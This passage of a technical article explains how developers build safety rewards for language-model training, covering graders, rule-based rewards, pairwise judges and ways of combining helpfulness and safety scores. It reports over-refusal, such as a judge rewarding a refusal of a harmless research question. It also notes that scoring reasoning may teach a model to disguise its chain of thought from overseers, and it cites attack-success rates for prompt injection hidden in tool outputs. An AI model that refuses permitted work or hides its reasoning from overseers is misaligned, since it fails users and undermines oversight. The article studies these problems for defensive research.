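| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | No rule |
| Says that it cannot comply | Required | Desired | No rule |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | No rule |
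| Provides resources such as links | Not used | Absence desired | Not used |
| Answers the request fully | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |

"No rule" means the grader still answers the question, but the answer affects the reward only through a fitted weight. The line about resources addresses the hotline problem in OpenAI's human data. Propositions express the preference in a single line that a developer can read and change.

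Rules rank responses by which propositions are true and which are false for each one. Mu and colleagues give a simplified set of rules. If the request calls for a hard refusal, a response is ideal when it refuses without judging the user, less good when it refuses but is judgemental, and unacceptable when it complies. If the model should answer the request, a response is ideal when it complies helpfully, less good when it complies unhelpfully, and unacceptable when it does not comply.

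The team gives the judge, which it calls a grader, a separate prompt for each proposition. The prompt contains a description of the relevant policy, a few examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The team uses the probabilities that the grader assigns to the two words rather than the word itself, so a doubtful case at 0.55 gets a different value from a clear one at 0.95.

When asked for code that infects visitors to a website, a model might respond in a rollout, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. That request is reprehensible." The grader might then give a probability of 0.98 that the response refuses, 0.90 that it is judgemental and 0.03 that it complies. To get the probability of each class, the team multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

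| Class | Calculation | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.98 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.03) | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Less good | 0.98 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.03) | 0.856 | 0.87 |
| Unacceptable | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the probabilities treats the propositions as independent, which is only roughly true because a response that refuses seldom also complies. The response's features are its three class probabilities and three proposition probabilities, and a fitted weight determines how much each one adds to the reward.

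The system that OpenAI used in training has five classes instead of three: ideal responses, acceptable responses with flaws of style, undesired but harmless responses, responses that do not follow from the conversation, and responses with disallowed content. A judgemental refusal counts as undesired, while one that merely cites a safety policy counts as acceptable with flaws of style. The full rules therefore penalize lecturing more than the simplified ones do.

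If the same reply were given to the question about stealing a base in baseball, the grader might again give a probability of 0.03 that it complies, but under the rules for safe requests the reply would then be unacceptable with a probability of 0.97. The score thus depends on which type of response the request calls for, and OpenAI took this from automatic labels. Human labellers disagreed with 15 percent of the labels for requests that should be answered, 10 percent of those for hard refusals and 4 percent of those for soft refusals. Where the automatic label is wrong, the reward favours the wrong behaviour even if the grader answers every question correctly.

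### How good the grader has to be

To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers generated a small set of conversations and labelled the propositions for 518 responses by hand. Of these, 268 were responses to requests the model should answer, 132 to requests it should meet with a hard refusal and 118 to requests it should meet with a soft refusal. For each proposition, the researchers ran the grader on the set, looked at its mistakes and rewrote the prompt, repeating this a few times. The human-labelled baseline needed ratings for about 27,000 responses, though each of the 518 took more work because it needed a label for every relevant proposition.

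The team tested graders of four sizes on this set, the largest comparable to GPT-4. The table also gives the accuracy on three of the propositions.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy | Disallowed content | Says it cannot comply | Adds content beyond a brief refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 91.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 8.2% |
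| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 29.1% | 10.1% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 88.8% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. Its 7 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no question suggests that it nearly always gave the same answer when the other was usually right. A developer who looked only at the average scores would also miss large differences between questions. The medium grader recognised disallowed content well, but it was right only 29 percent of the time about whether a response says it cannot comply, far less often than the small grader.

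Even the largest grader was only 83 percent accurate at judging whether a response fully answers the request, its lowest score on any question. This question is the hardest because the grader has to know what a complete and accurate answer would contain. The accuracies may also be slightly too high, since the team tuned the prompts on the same set it used to measure accuracy.

Mu and colleagues then trained a medium-sized model with each grader. Safety stayed about the same whichever grader they used, but over-refusal fell as the grader grew. With a small grader, the trained model mostly learned to refuse in good style. With a medium-sized one, it refused less often but in worse style, and only the largest grader produced good results on both over-refusal and style. With the small grader, the finished reward also ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 0.9 percent of comparisons for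 hard refusals, but in 17.3 percent for requests that the model should answer. The largest grader reduced these errors to 0.3 and 1.5 percent. A weak grader therefore mainly harms people with legitimate requests, which a test using only harmful prompts would not reveal.

OpenAI's grader was a helpful-only model, fine-tuned without any safety data, so it would write disallowed content itself. Mu and colleagues found that it labelled such content with higher precision than a model with safety training. They do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that safety training teaches a model to react to harmful text, which interferes with classifying it. That would also fit the behaviour of the Llama model that answered prompts about self-harm instead of filling in Lyu and Rahmani's form.

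Propositions work well when a developer can break a policy into explicit, easily checked parts. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good. Some safety questions are difficult for the same reason. A judge can easily check whether a response "contains a short apology", but whether an explanation of a toxin gives too much detail depends on the toxin, the specific details and what is already common knowledge.

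### Giving the judge the whole specification

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can handle more of the policy at once. OpenAI uses this ability in Deliberative Alignment, a 2024 method that trains its o-series models to reason about the safety policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and how OpenAI adapted it for GPT-5.

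Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that defines which responses are safe. To create fine-tuning examples, OpenAI adds the specification to the prompt and records a reasoning model's chain of thought and answer. It then removes the specification from the prompt, so that the model trained on the examples has to learn its contents. A judge, also a reasoning model, can read the specification and filters out examples with unsafe answers.

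Without the specification, the judge would have to rely on its own idea of harm. Mu and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for this, because an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. A judge given the specification can also apply distinctions it would be unlikely to make otherwise. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed guidance.

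In the reinforcement learning stage, the safety score ranges from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The scorer receives the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning, and there is a good argument for this. If the reasoning affects the reward, the trained model may learn to make it look harmless without changing what it does, and developers can then no longer use the reasoning to detect bad intentions.

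The argument for scoring the reasoning is that it can contain dangerous details even when the answer is a refusal, which is why DeepSeek's safety reward model scores both. When users can read the full reasoning, as they can with many open-weight models, a recipe there is as harmful as one in the answer. A company that shows users only the answer has more to gain from leaving the reasoning unscored.

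Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, rebuilt the fine-tuning stage of Deliberative Alignment for open models. They wrote specifications for twelve hazard categories, each with objectives, rules, default behaviours and style guidelines. GPT-4o sorted the requests into categories and later filtered out poor reasoning and responses, which left 500 examples.

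The team also tested whether a long list of rules helps a model more than a short principle with a few example cases. It added one or the other to the models' prompts, then attacked the models with PAIR, a program that keeps rephrasing a harmful request until the model complies. Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score was 38 with no added text, 64 with the long rules and 58 with the principle and cases. For Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, the scores were 69, 41 and 39. The long rules thus made Llama less safe and Deepthought safer, and the principle and cases did slightly better than the rules for both. The long rules also made all the tested models less helpful on safe requests.

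Jin and colleagues think that a detailed list draws a model's attention to the hazards on it and away from those that are missing. If judges have the same weakness, they would pass kinds of harmful responses that the specification doesn't mention. The experiment didn't test this, because its models answered requests and did not grade responses. The experiment is still a reason to try adding example cases to a judge's rubric before adding more rules.

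### From the user's intent to meaningful facilitation

OpenAI changed the content of its policy as well as the method. The earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse prompts that sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The decision depended on what the user appeared to want.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both are requests for the same current, battery type, wire length and resistance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse according to intent, answered it in full. The second sounds slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused it. A judge that checked only whether each response suited the apparent intent could have approved both responses, even though the first gave out the information that the second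 withheld.

The policy of 2025 uses "meaningful facilitation" as the threshold for harm. The judge has to decide whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action. The policy considers several ways in which it might:

- step-by-step guidance
- help with troubleshooting
- disclosure of sensitive data
- ideas for wrongdoing

Highly actionable or targeted help is unsafe, while high-level or general information is allowed.

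In the earlier example of phishing emails and spam filters, the ready-to-send email with steps for evading filters clearly fails this test, while the explanation of general tricks passes. If the explanation also listed the exact changes that get a particular email past a particular filter, it would fail too, even with the same user and stated purpose. The judge needs some knowledge of spam filters to identify where the explanation would start to fail.

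Intent matters only when a user clearly states a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow. The judge needs the prompt as well as the response to apply this exception.

OpenAI's own evaluation shows why intent is a poor basis for other judgments. The company used a reasoning model to sort test prompts by intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. Yuan and colleagues note that this classifier leaned towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. They add that a request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common software flaw, can be read as dual-use or malicious.

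A test of the new approach compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with refusal training and the other with safe-completions. The safe-completions model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. The models differed in their whole safety training, including the fine-tuning examples and the reward, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new threshold.

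### Comparing rollouts in pairs

A judge that has trouble scoring a response on an absolute scale may still be able to tell which of two responses is better. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used this idea to train agents, models that carry out tasks over several steps with tools such as file access or web services. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent make a plan, optionally write a safety check, and then either act or call a tool that refuses the task.

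For every task, the agent produces four rollouts. GPT-4o, the judge, sees each possible pair of them, including the reasoning and all the tool calls, and says which is better or declares a tie. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The score of a rollout is the sum of its points against the other three:

R(tᵢ) = Σ P(tᵢ, tⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Four rollouts need six pairwise comparisons and get scores between 0 and 3. In general, n rollouts need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For eight responses to each of 500 requests, that means 14,000 judge calls, compared with 4,000 if the judge scores each response separately.

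Agarwal and colleagues give an example from training in which a user made a harmless request for a summary of research on sound frequencies in therapy. The agent had access to a folder of files. The advantages below are for the comparison score only and exclude the smaller terms for format and length that MOSAIC also uses.

| Rollout | Points against the other three | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
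| Finds a research paper in the folder and summarises it | 1, 0.5, 1 | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refuses | 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| Answers from general knowledge | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Lists common frequency ranges | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | −1.26 |

The best answer won, but the refusal came second and got a positive advantage, so this update made refusing a harmless question more likely. This happened despite an instruction in the judge's prompt not to favour refusals of benign tasks. Agarwal and colleagues include the example to show that some excess caution remains. The verdicts were also inconsistent. The summary beat the refusal, and the refusal beat the answer from general knowledge, but the summary only tied with that answer. Adding up the points still gives a usable ranking when verdicts conflict like this.

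Pairwise scores also have no zero point. The scores of four rollouts always add up to 6, whether all four are safe or all four are dangerous. If all four are dangerous, the least dangerous one normally gets a positive advantage. Safety reward models trained only on rankings have the same problem, which Meta and others addressed with separate safe or unsafe labels.

Agarwal and colleagues' short prompt for pairwise judging contains a small behaviour policy, although they present the method as a way to avoid writing an absolute rubric. Under this policy, the agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately, not refuse benign ones, and lean towards helping in borderline cases. A company with a detailed policy would still have to put it into the prompt, because a comparison alone does not show which kind of refusal the company prefers.

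The team compared this pairwise judge with one that labelled each rollout "appropriate" or "inappropriate" under the same instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B once with each judge, and repeated the pairwise run six times to see how much the results varied.

| Measure | Pairwise judge | Range in six repeats | Single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 87% | 75–94% | 79% |
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.09 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.14 |
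| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeeded | 42% | 29–56% | 51% |
| Attacks hidden in tool outputs that succeeded | 33% | 25–43% | 44% |
| Score on benign tasks attempted | 0.61 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.54 |
| Benign tasks refused | 15% | 8–31% | 10% |

The pairwise judge looks better on most measures, but only the differences for attacks hidden in tool outputs and for the quality of work on benign tasks fall outside the range of the repeats. The others could be chance, and even these two rest on a single run with labels. The experiment also compares pairwise judging with only the coarsest kind of single score. A judge that rated each rollout from 0 to 1 might do as well as the pairwise judge with fewer calls.

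In one training run, the judge preferred the rollout that came first in its prompt about 60 percent of the time and the one that came second about 40 percent. MOSAIC randomises the order, so the bias does not favour any rollout on average, but it adds noise to the reward. Suppose four rollouts are equally good, and the judge correctly calls five of the six comparisons ties but in the sixth picks the rollout that came first. The scores are then 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the winner and loser of that one comparison get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. A developer could run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, but this would double the number of judge calls.

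Noise of this kind matters more as training goes on. The share of ties rose from about 50 percent to about 75 percent in the first 50 steps and then levelled off. With fewer informative comparisons, a larger part of the reward may come from arbitrary order effects. More ties also do not mean that the agent has become safe, since four equally bad rollouts tie as well.

The method does not depend on GPT-4o. With Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, as the judge, the trained agent refused 84 percent of harmful tasks and 24 percent of benign ones. In a run with GPT-4o as the judge, it refused 88 percent and 11 percent. Before training, the agent refused 74 percent of harmful tasks. Both differences between the judges are within the range of the repeated runs.

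### Guidelines for each request

A judge given a general rubric has to work out how the rubric applies to each request. For a question about a dangerous chemical, the judge has to identify which details would be harmful and which advice would be useful before it can check whether the response contains them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, had another language model work this out in advance.

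SAVeR² trains reasoning models on harmful prompts using four rewards, which measure whether the reasoning identifies the danger, the response is free of malicious content, the reasoning and answer agree, and the answer gives useful advice. Before training, a model other than the grader writes guidelines for three of these rewards. For each prompt, they describe what good safety reasoning should cover, what harmful content might appear, and what safe advice a helpful answer could include. The grader receives the matching guideline with every response.

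Sun and colleagues compared the grader's scores, which run from 0 to 1, with scores from human annotators. The table shows the average error.

| Grader | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.158 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.279 | 0.201 |

The guidelines reduced the error by 36 percent for GPT-4o and 28 percent for the much smaller Qwen model, though Qwen with guidelines was still less accurate than GPT-4o without them. The guidelines add modest overhead because the model writes them once per prompt and the grader can reuse them for every rollout. But reusing a guideline also repeats any mistake in it. If the guideline for a prompt omits an important danger, the grader may give full marks to reasoning that overlooks it.

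Training with the less accurate grader, Qwen, made the model only slightly less safe than training with GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 52.6 percent of harmful prompts on average across two tests before training, 97.5 percent after training with Qwen's scores, and 98.7 percent after training with GPT-4o's. The size of the grader also hardly affected safety in OpenAI's experiments. It did affect over-refusal, which Sun and colleagues' comparison of the two graders doesn't measure because it covers only harmful prompts.

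### Scores that tell rollouts apart

GRPO needs rewards to differ within a group of rollouts, so even an accurate judge is of little use if its scores are too coarse. Suppose a judge estimates that four rollouts have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of being harmful. If a developer turns these estimates into rewards with a cut-off at 0.5, all four rollouts get the same reward. Using one minus the probability instead gives rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which preserves the differences.

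| Probability of harm | Reward with cut-off | Advantage | Reward of 1 − probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +1.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.34 |

The cut-off removes the differences between the rollouts. With the continuous score, GRPO makes the rollout that seems least harmful more likely and the one that seems most harmful less likely.

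Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied how often the training signal disappears. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward based only on whether each response was safe or unsafe. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe, so all the advantages were zero.

If the model gives a safe response to a request with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

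P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a safe response | Mixed groups, G = 4 | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

The requests on which the model most needs correction therefore produce the fewest useful groups. Larger groups help, but doubling the group size also doubles the number of rollouts to generate and judge. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that is safe 99 percent of the time also produces few mixed groups, which is harmless because there is little left to learn. But GRPO treats a group of eight safe responses and a group of eight dangerous ones the same way.

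When the advantages are zero, only the other terms in the training objective still change the model. One is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Many developers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards variety so that the model keeps exploring. Chen and colleagues show that if all the responses within reach are unsafe, these two terms make the probabilities of the unsafe responses more even. Suppose the starting model gives one kind of unsafe response 90 percent of the time and another kind 10 percent. If the two terms have equal weight, the shares move towards 75 and 25 percent, but every response is still unsafe. In the team's training runs on difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while their variety increased.

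Continuous scores keep the advantages from collapsing, but the differences between them have to reflect how bad the responses are. A probability of harm instead measures the judge's confidence that a response is harmful. The judge might assign a 95 percent probability that a mild insult breaks the policy and only 60 percent for a dangerous recipe in vague wording. A reward of one minus the probability would then favour the recipe, and training could teach the model to write harmful responses that are hard to recognise. OpenAI's safety score for GPT-5 avoids part of this problem because its scale is based on the severity of the violation.

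Developers can also get intermediate scores by adding up separate criteria. One of the SAVeR² prompts gives half a point for covering all the main risks and half a point for keeping the reasoning harmless. Only three scores are possible, so ties within a group of four will be frequent. Another prompt, for harmless requests that look risky, gives 0.2 points for each of five criteria, such as explaining the risks and offering a safe solution. A response that contains harmful content scores 0 even if it meets the other criteria.

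If the model never writes a safe response to a prompt, no scoring scale can reward one. Chen and colleagues point out that an unsafe response can get a positive advantage because the others in its group are worse, as the one with a 0.6 probability of harm did above. Their method, Beacon, uses continuous scores and also trains the model to imitate a safe reference response for each harmful prompt. Without the references, Beacon's average safety error on Qwen3-8B rose from 1.9 to 4.7 percent. In the team's tests on the same model, three existing methods for repairing collapsed advantages had errors of about 16 percent, no better than ordinary GRPO.

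Adding the references to a version of Beacon without its protections for harmless prompts raised over-refusal from 10.2 to 14.4 percent. In the full method it was 1.2 percent, because the method used a separate reward for harmless prompts that took usefulness into account, and a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on them.

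## Combining the scores into one reward

GRPO and PPO need a single reward for each rollout, but a helpfulness reward model and a safety judge produce two scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that optimising a model only for the verdicts of a guard classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can make it degenerate. The report therefore also tests a hybrid reward that includes a helpfulness score.

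Developers merge the two scores in four main ways. They add them, multiply them, switch between them, or maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm. The phishing question from earlier shows how the results differ. Let h be the helpfulness score and s the safety score, both between 0 and 1, and suppose the trained model samples these four responses:

- A is a ready-to-send phishing email with steps for evading filters (h = 0.9, s = 0).
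- B explains the general tricks and how staff can spot them (h = 0.7, s = 1).
- C is a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1).
- D is B's explanation plus some of the exact changes that get an email past a particular filter (h = 0.8, s = 0.6).

B should get the highest reward and A the lowest. Whether C or D should come second depends on whether the developer considers a minor violation worse than a useless refusal.

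| Response | h + 0.5s | h + 3s | h × s | Switch to s below 0.5 | h − 0.2(1 − s) | h − 1(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: phishing kit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B: safe overview | 1.20 | 3.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.60 | 3.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D: too much detail | 1.10 | 2.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

### Adding a weighted safety term

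The simplest reward is r = h + w·s, where the weight w sets how much safety counts. For these four responses, w must be above 0.25 for B to get the highest reward, above 0.8 for the refusal to get a higher reward than the phishing kit, and below 1.75 for D to get a higher reward than the refusal. With w at 0.5, B gets the highest reward, but GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of −1.53 and the phishing kit only −0.22, so the update mostly teaches the model not to refuse. With w at 3, the refusal gets an advantage of +0.50, and the model learns to refuse a question it should answer.

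Other requests would give other bounds, which makes it hard to choose w by hand. For rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data instead. The total reward is the score of the helpful-only reward model plus a weighted sum of the features that the grader extracts from the response:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability from the grader, for example that the response is judgemental or that it belongs to the ideal class. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on the type of response that the request calls for. The weights minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt:

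loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

Suppose the helpful-only reward model gives 0.5 to a clean refusal of a request for malicious code and 2.0 to the code itself. If the weighted features add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 0.5 from the code, the totals are 2.0 and 1.5. The refusal now scores higher, but only by 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. Doubling the weights gives totals of 3.5 and 1.0, and the loss falls to zero.

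The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the hinge loss stays at zero once the gap reaches 1, so fitting with it doesn't make the safety term larger than necessary. The team also used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, at the highest setting that did not increase ranking errors on test data. Keeping the safety term small allows differences in the helpful-only score to determine the ranking of responses that the rules treat alike.

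The ranked responses used to fit the weights are synthetic. For each request that called for a hard refusal, a helpful-only model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the disallowed content. Mu and colleagues checked each response for the intended traits and resampled any that lacked them. The written rules then determined the ranking, so nobody had to label the pairs. They generated four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts but found that around 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

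The method has two weak points. The grader helps to check the synthetic responses and also supplies the features, so if it makes a mistake consistently, fitting the weights may neither correct nor reveal it. The weights also compensate for one particular helpful-only reward model, whose scores are part of the loss, so a developer who replaces that model has to fit them again, though this is quick.

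The team also tried setting the weights by hand. It gave the same values to all types of response:

| Class of response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 |
| Acceptable, with flaws of style | 1/3 |
| Undesired but harmless | −1/3 |
| Does not follow from the conversation | −1/3 |
| Disallowed content | −1 |

In a second version, the team multiplied all the weights by ten. The trained model refused 9.7 percent of safe requests with the basic weights and 12.3 percent with the larger ones, compared with 6.3 percent with fitted weights. Unsafe responses fell from 5.5 percent with fitted weights to 3.8 percent with the basic weights and 1.4 percent with the larger ones. (The headings for these two measures appear to be swapped in the paper's table of raw results, which contradicts the text as printed.) The standard errors are between 0.5 and 1.6 points, so the difference in over-refusal between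 the basic and fitted weights could be due to chance.

The basic weights had a clearer effect on style. With them, only 2.9 percent of hard refusals were in the ideal style, compared with 67.5 percent with the larger weights and 76.7 percent with the fitted ones. The basic weights were probably too small relative to the helpful-only score to influence details such as tone.

Hand-set weights can also depend on the type of prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward in the style of Mu and colleagues in which a safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. If the prompt is only sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 points and answering earns another 1.0, so a needless refusal loses two-thirds of the points. Like rule-based rewards, this method requires a correct label for each prompt.

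### Multiplying the scores

For safe-completions, OpenAI multiplies the two scores:

r = h · s

Yuan and colleagues explain that when the scores are multiplied, a response can get a high reward only if it is both helpful and safe. A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, and an unhelpful response gets little even if it is perfectly safe. Multiplying also removes the need to choose a weight. In the example, the product puts the four responses in the order B, D, C, A.

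The helpfulness score covers both direct help, which fulfils the request, and indirect help, which serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals. Indirect help can include explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives. The reward model gives one score, which is high if the response does well on either kind. When asked the question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, GPT-5 declined to give currents and resistances, but referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

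For this formula to work, h has to count indirect help. If h measured only whether the response did what the user asked, a refusal would score 0 and get the same reward as the phishing kit, so training would not favor refusing over causing harm. If a refusal with useful alternatives has an h of 0.5, its reward is 0.5, slightly more than the 0.48 for D.

Multiplying the scores heavily penalizes only severe violations. A fifth response with one detail too many, an h of 0.9 and an s of 0.8 would get a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the fully safe overview's. Even D, which gives exact changes for a particular filter, gets an advantage of +0.57 in the original group of four, while the bare refusal gets −0.78. A developer who wants safe answers to get higher rewards than answers with minor violations has to make the safety score drop steeply for even a minor violation.

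*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also multiplies a safety reward by a helpfulness reward, to train a small Mistral model on four safety policies. The gains often came from more helpful responses at the same or slightly lower safety, an exchange that multiplying the two rewards permits.

Multiplying also means that an error in the safety score changes the reward most when the response is most helpful. If the judge's safety score is 0.1 too high, D's reward rises by 0.08 and the bare refusal's by only 0.01. If all the rollouts for a request are severely unsafe, all the products are zero, and so are the advantages.

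*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for self-driving cars, identifies another problem with using this kind of reward with GRPO. Its reward is a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as comfort and progress, multiplied by zero if the car collides or leaves the road. Groups that contain unsafe routes have a larger spread of rewards, so GRPO gives them less weight when it divides by the standard deviation.

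The same thing can happen with text. Four safe responses with rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.11, and the worst one gets an advantage of −1.34. If the worst response is unsafe and gets 0 instead of 0.6, the standard deviation rises to 0.35 and its advantage is −1.70. The unsafe response is 0.7 behind the next one instead of 0.1, but its penalty is only about a quarter larger. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty stays proportional to how far the response's reward is below the group's mean.

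### Switching from one score to the other

Meta used a switch for Llama 2. Developers tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses, and for these the safety reward model alone supplied the reward. For all other prompts, the helpfulness reward model did, unless the response's safety score was below 0.15:

- r = s, if the prompt has a safety tag or s < 0.15
- r = h, otherwise

This rule uses each reward model mainly on the prompts it scores most accurately. If a slightly unsafe joke in a poem scores below the safety cut-off, its humor cannot make up for that score. An ordinary answer does not lose points for being a little less cautious than another.

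The switch does badly on borderline requests whether or not they have a tag. If the phishing question has one, the scores are 0 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 0.6 for D. The bare refusal and the safe overview get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the overview over the refusal. Without a tag, and with a cut-off of 0.5, D gets the highest reward, 0.8, because its safety score passes the cut-off and the reward then depends only on helpfulness.

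A switch also creates a jump in reward at the cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.5, a detailed answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.49 if its safety score is 0.49, but 0.8 if its safety score is 0.50. Training therefore encourages responses that are only just safe enough. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.4, while the bare refusal, which passes the cut-off, gets its helpfulness score of 0.1. The update compares the two rewards directly, even though one is a safety score and the other is a helpfulness score.

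Meta's cut-off was low. On its safety test set, 89 percent of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all the unsafe responses scored that low. If the same rates held for prompts without a tag, helpfulness alone would determine the reward for nearly half of the unsafe responses to them. A higher cut-off would catch more of these but would also replace the helpfulness score with the safety score for more harmless responses.

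*SafeSearch* (2025) avoids some of these problems with a switch. It trains agents that search the web, using a utility reward for one dataset and a safety reward for another. Within the safety dataset, an unsafe final answer gets a fixed negative score, and a safe one gets a score that rises with its helpfulness. If the negative score is −1, the phishing kit would get −1, the refusal 0.1 and the overview 0.7. The refusal no longer ties with the overview, and no unsafe answer can beat a safe one. But the safety label is either yes or no, so the judge has to treat D as fully safe or fully unsafe, and if it calls D safe, D gets the highest score again.

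### Limiting the average harm

A developer might instead want the most helpful model that stays within a set limit on harm. Dai and colleagues first wrote this goal as a limit on every response, whose cost should never be above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise the average of R, subject to average of C + d ≤ 0

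R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost from their safety model, and d is a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve the problem, they subtract the cost from the reward with a multiplier λ, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. With 1 − s as the cost, the reward in the phishing example is

r = h − λ(1 − s)

If λ is 0.2, D gets the highest reward, 0.72, and the phishing kit (A) ties with the safe overview (B) at 0.70. Training on this reward produces more responses like A and D, which raises the average cost and therefore λ. Once λ is above 0.25, B gets a higher reward than D. At 0.8, the refusal ties with A. When λ reaches 1, B gets 0.70, D gets 0.40, the refusal gets 0.10 and A gets −0.10.

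The formula can be rearranged as h + λs − λ. The last term is the same for every response, so at any given moment the reward ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum with w = λ, but λ changes during training. Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 did less well than the changing λ.

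*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also take images, gives the update rule for the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J

J is a moving average of the cost, measured relative to the limit, and α is a learning rate. With λ at 1, α at 0.1 and J at 0.5, the logarithm rises by 0.05 and λ becomes about 1.05. With J at −0.5, λ falls to about 0.95. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ always stays positive. But the change in the logarithm is proportional to λ, so if a long safe period has reduced λ to 0.1, the same excess cost raises it by only about 0.5 percent. The penalty could be slow to return when the model starts to misbehave.

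The method also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, which keeps its size steady. At λ = 1, helpfulness and cost each have half the weight, and at λ = 9, cost has 90 percent.

A limit on the average still allows individual harmful responses. If the average of 1 − s may not exceed 0.1, a model can write a phishing kit one time in ten and still meet the limit, as long as its other responses are perfectly safe. The cost model in Safe RLHF also gives negative costs to harmless responses, so very safe responses can offset very dangerous ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is zero.

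Later methods change the limit for this reason. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) requires a probabilistic guarantee that the model meets the constraint, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Developers using these methods still have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but a limit on harm is easier to explain and defend than a weight of 1.3.

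### Scores on different scales

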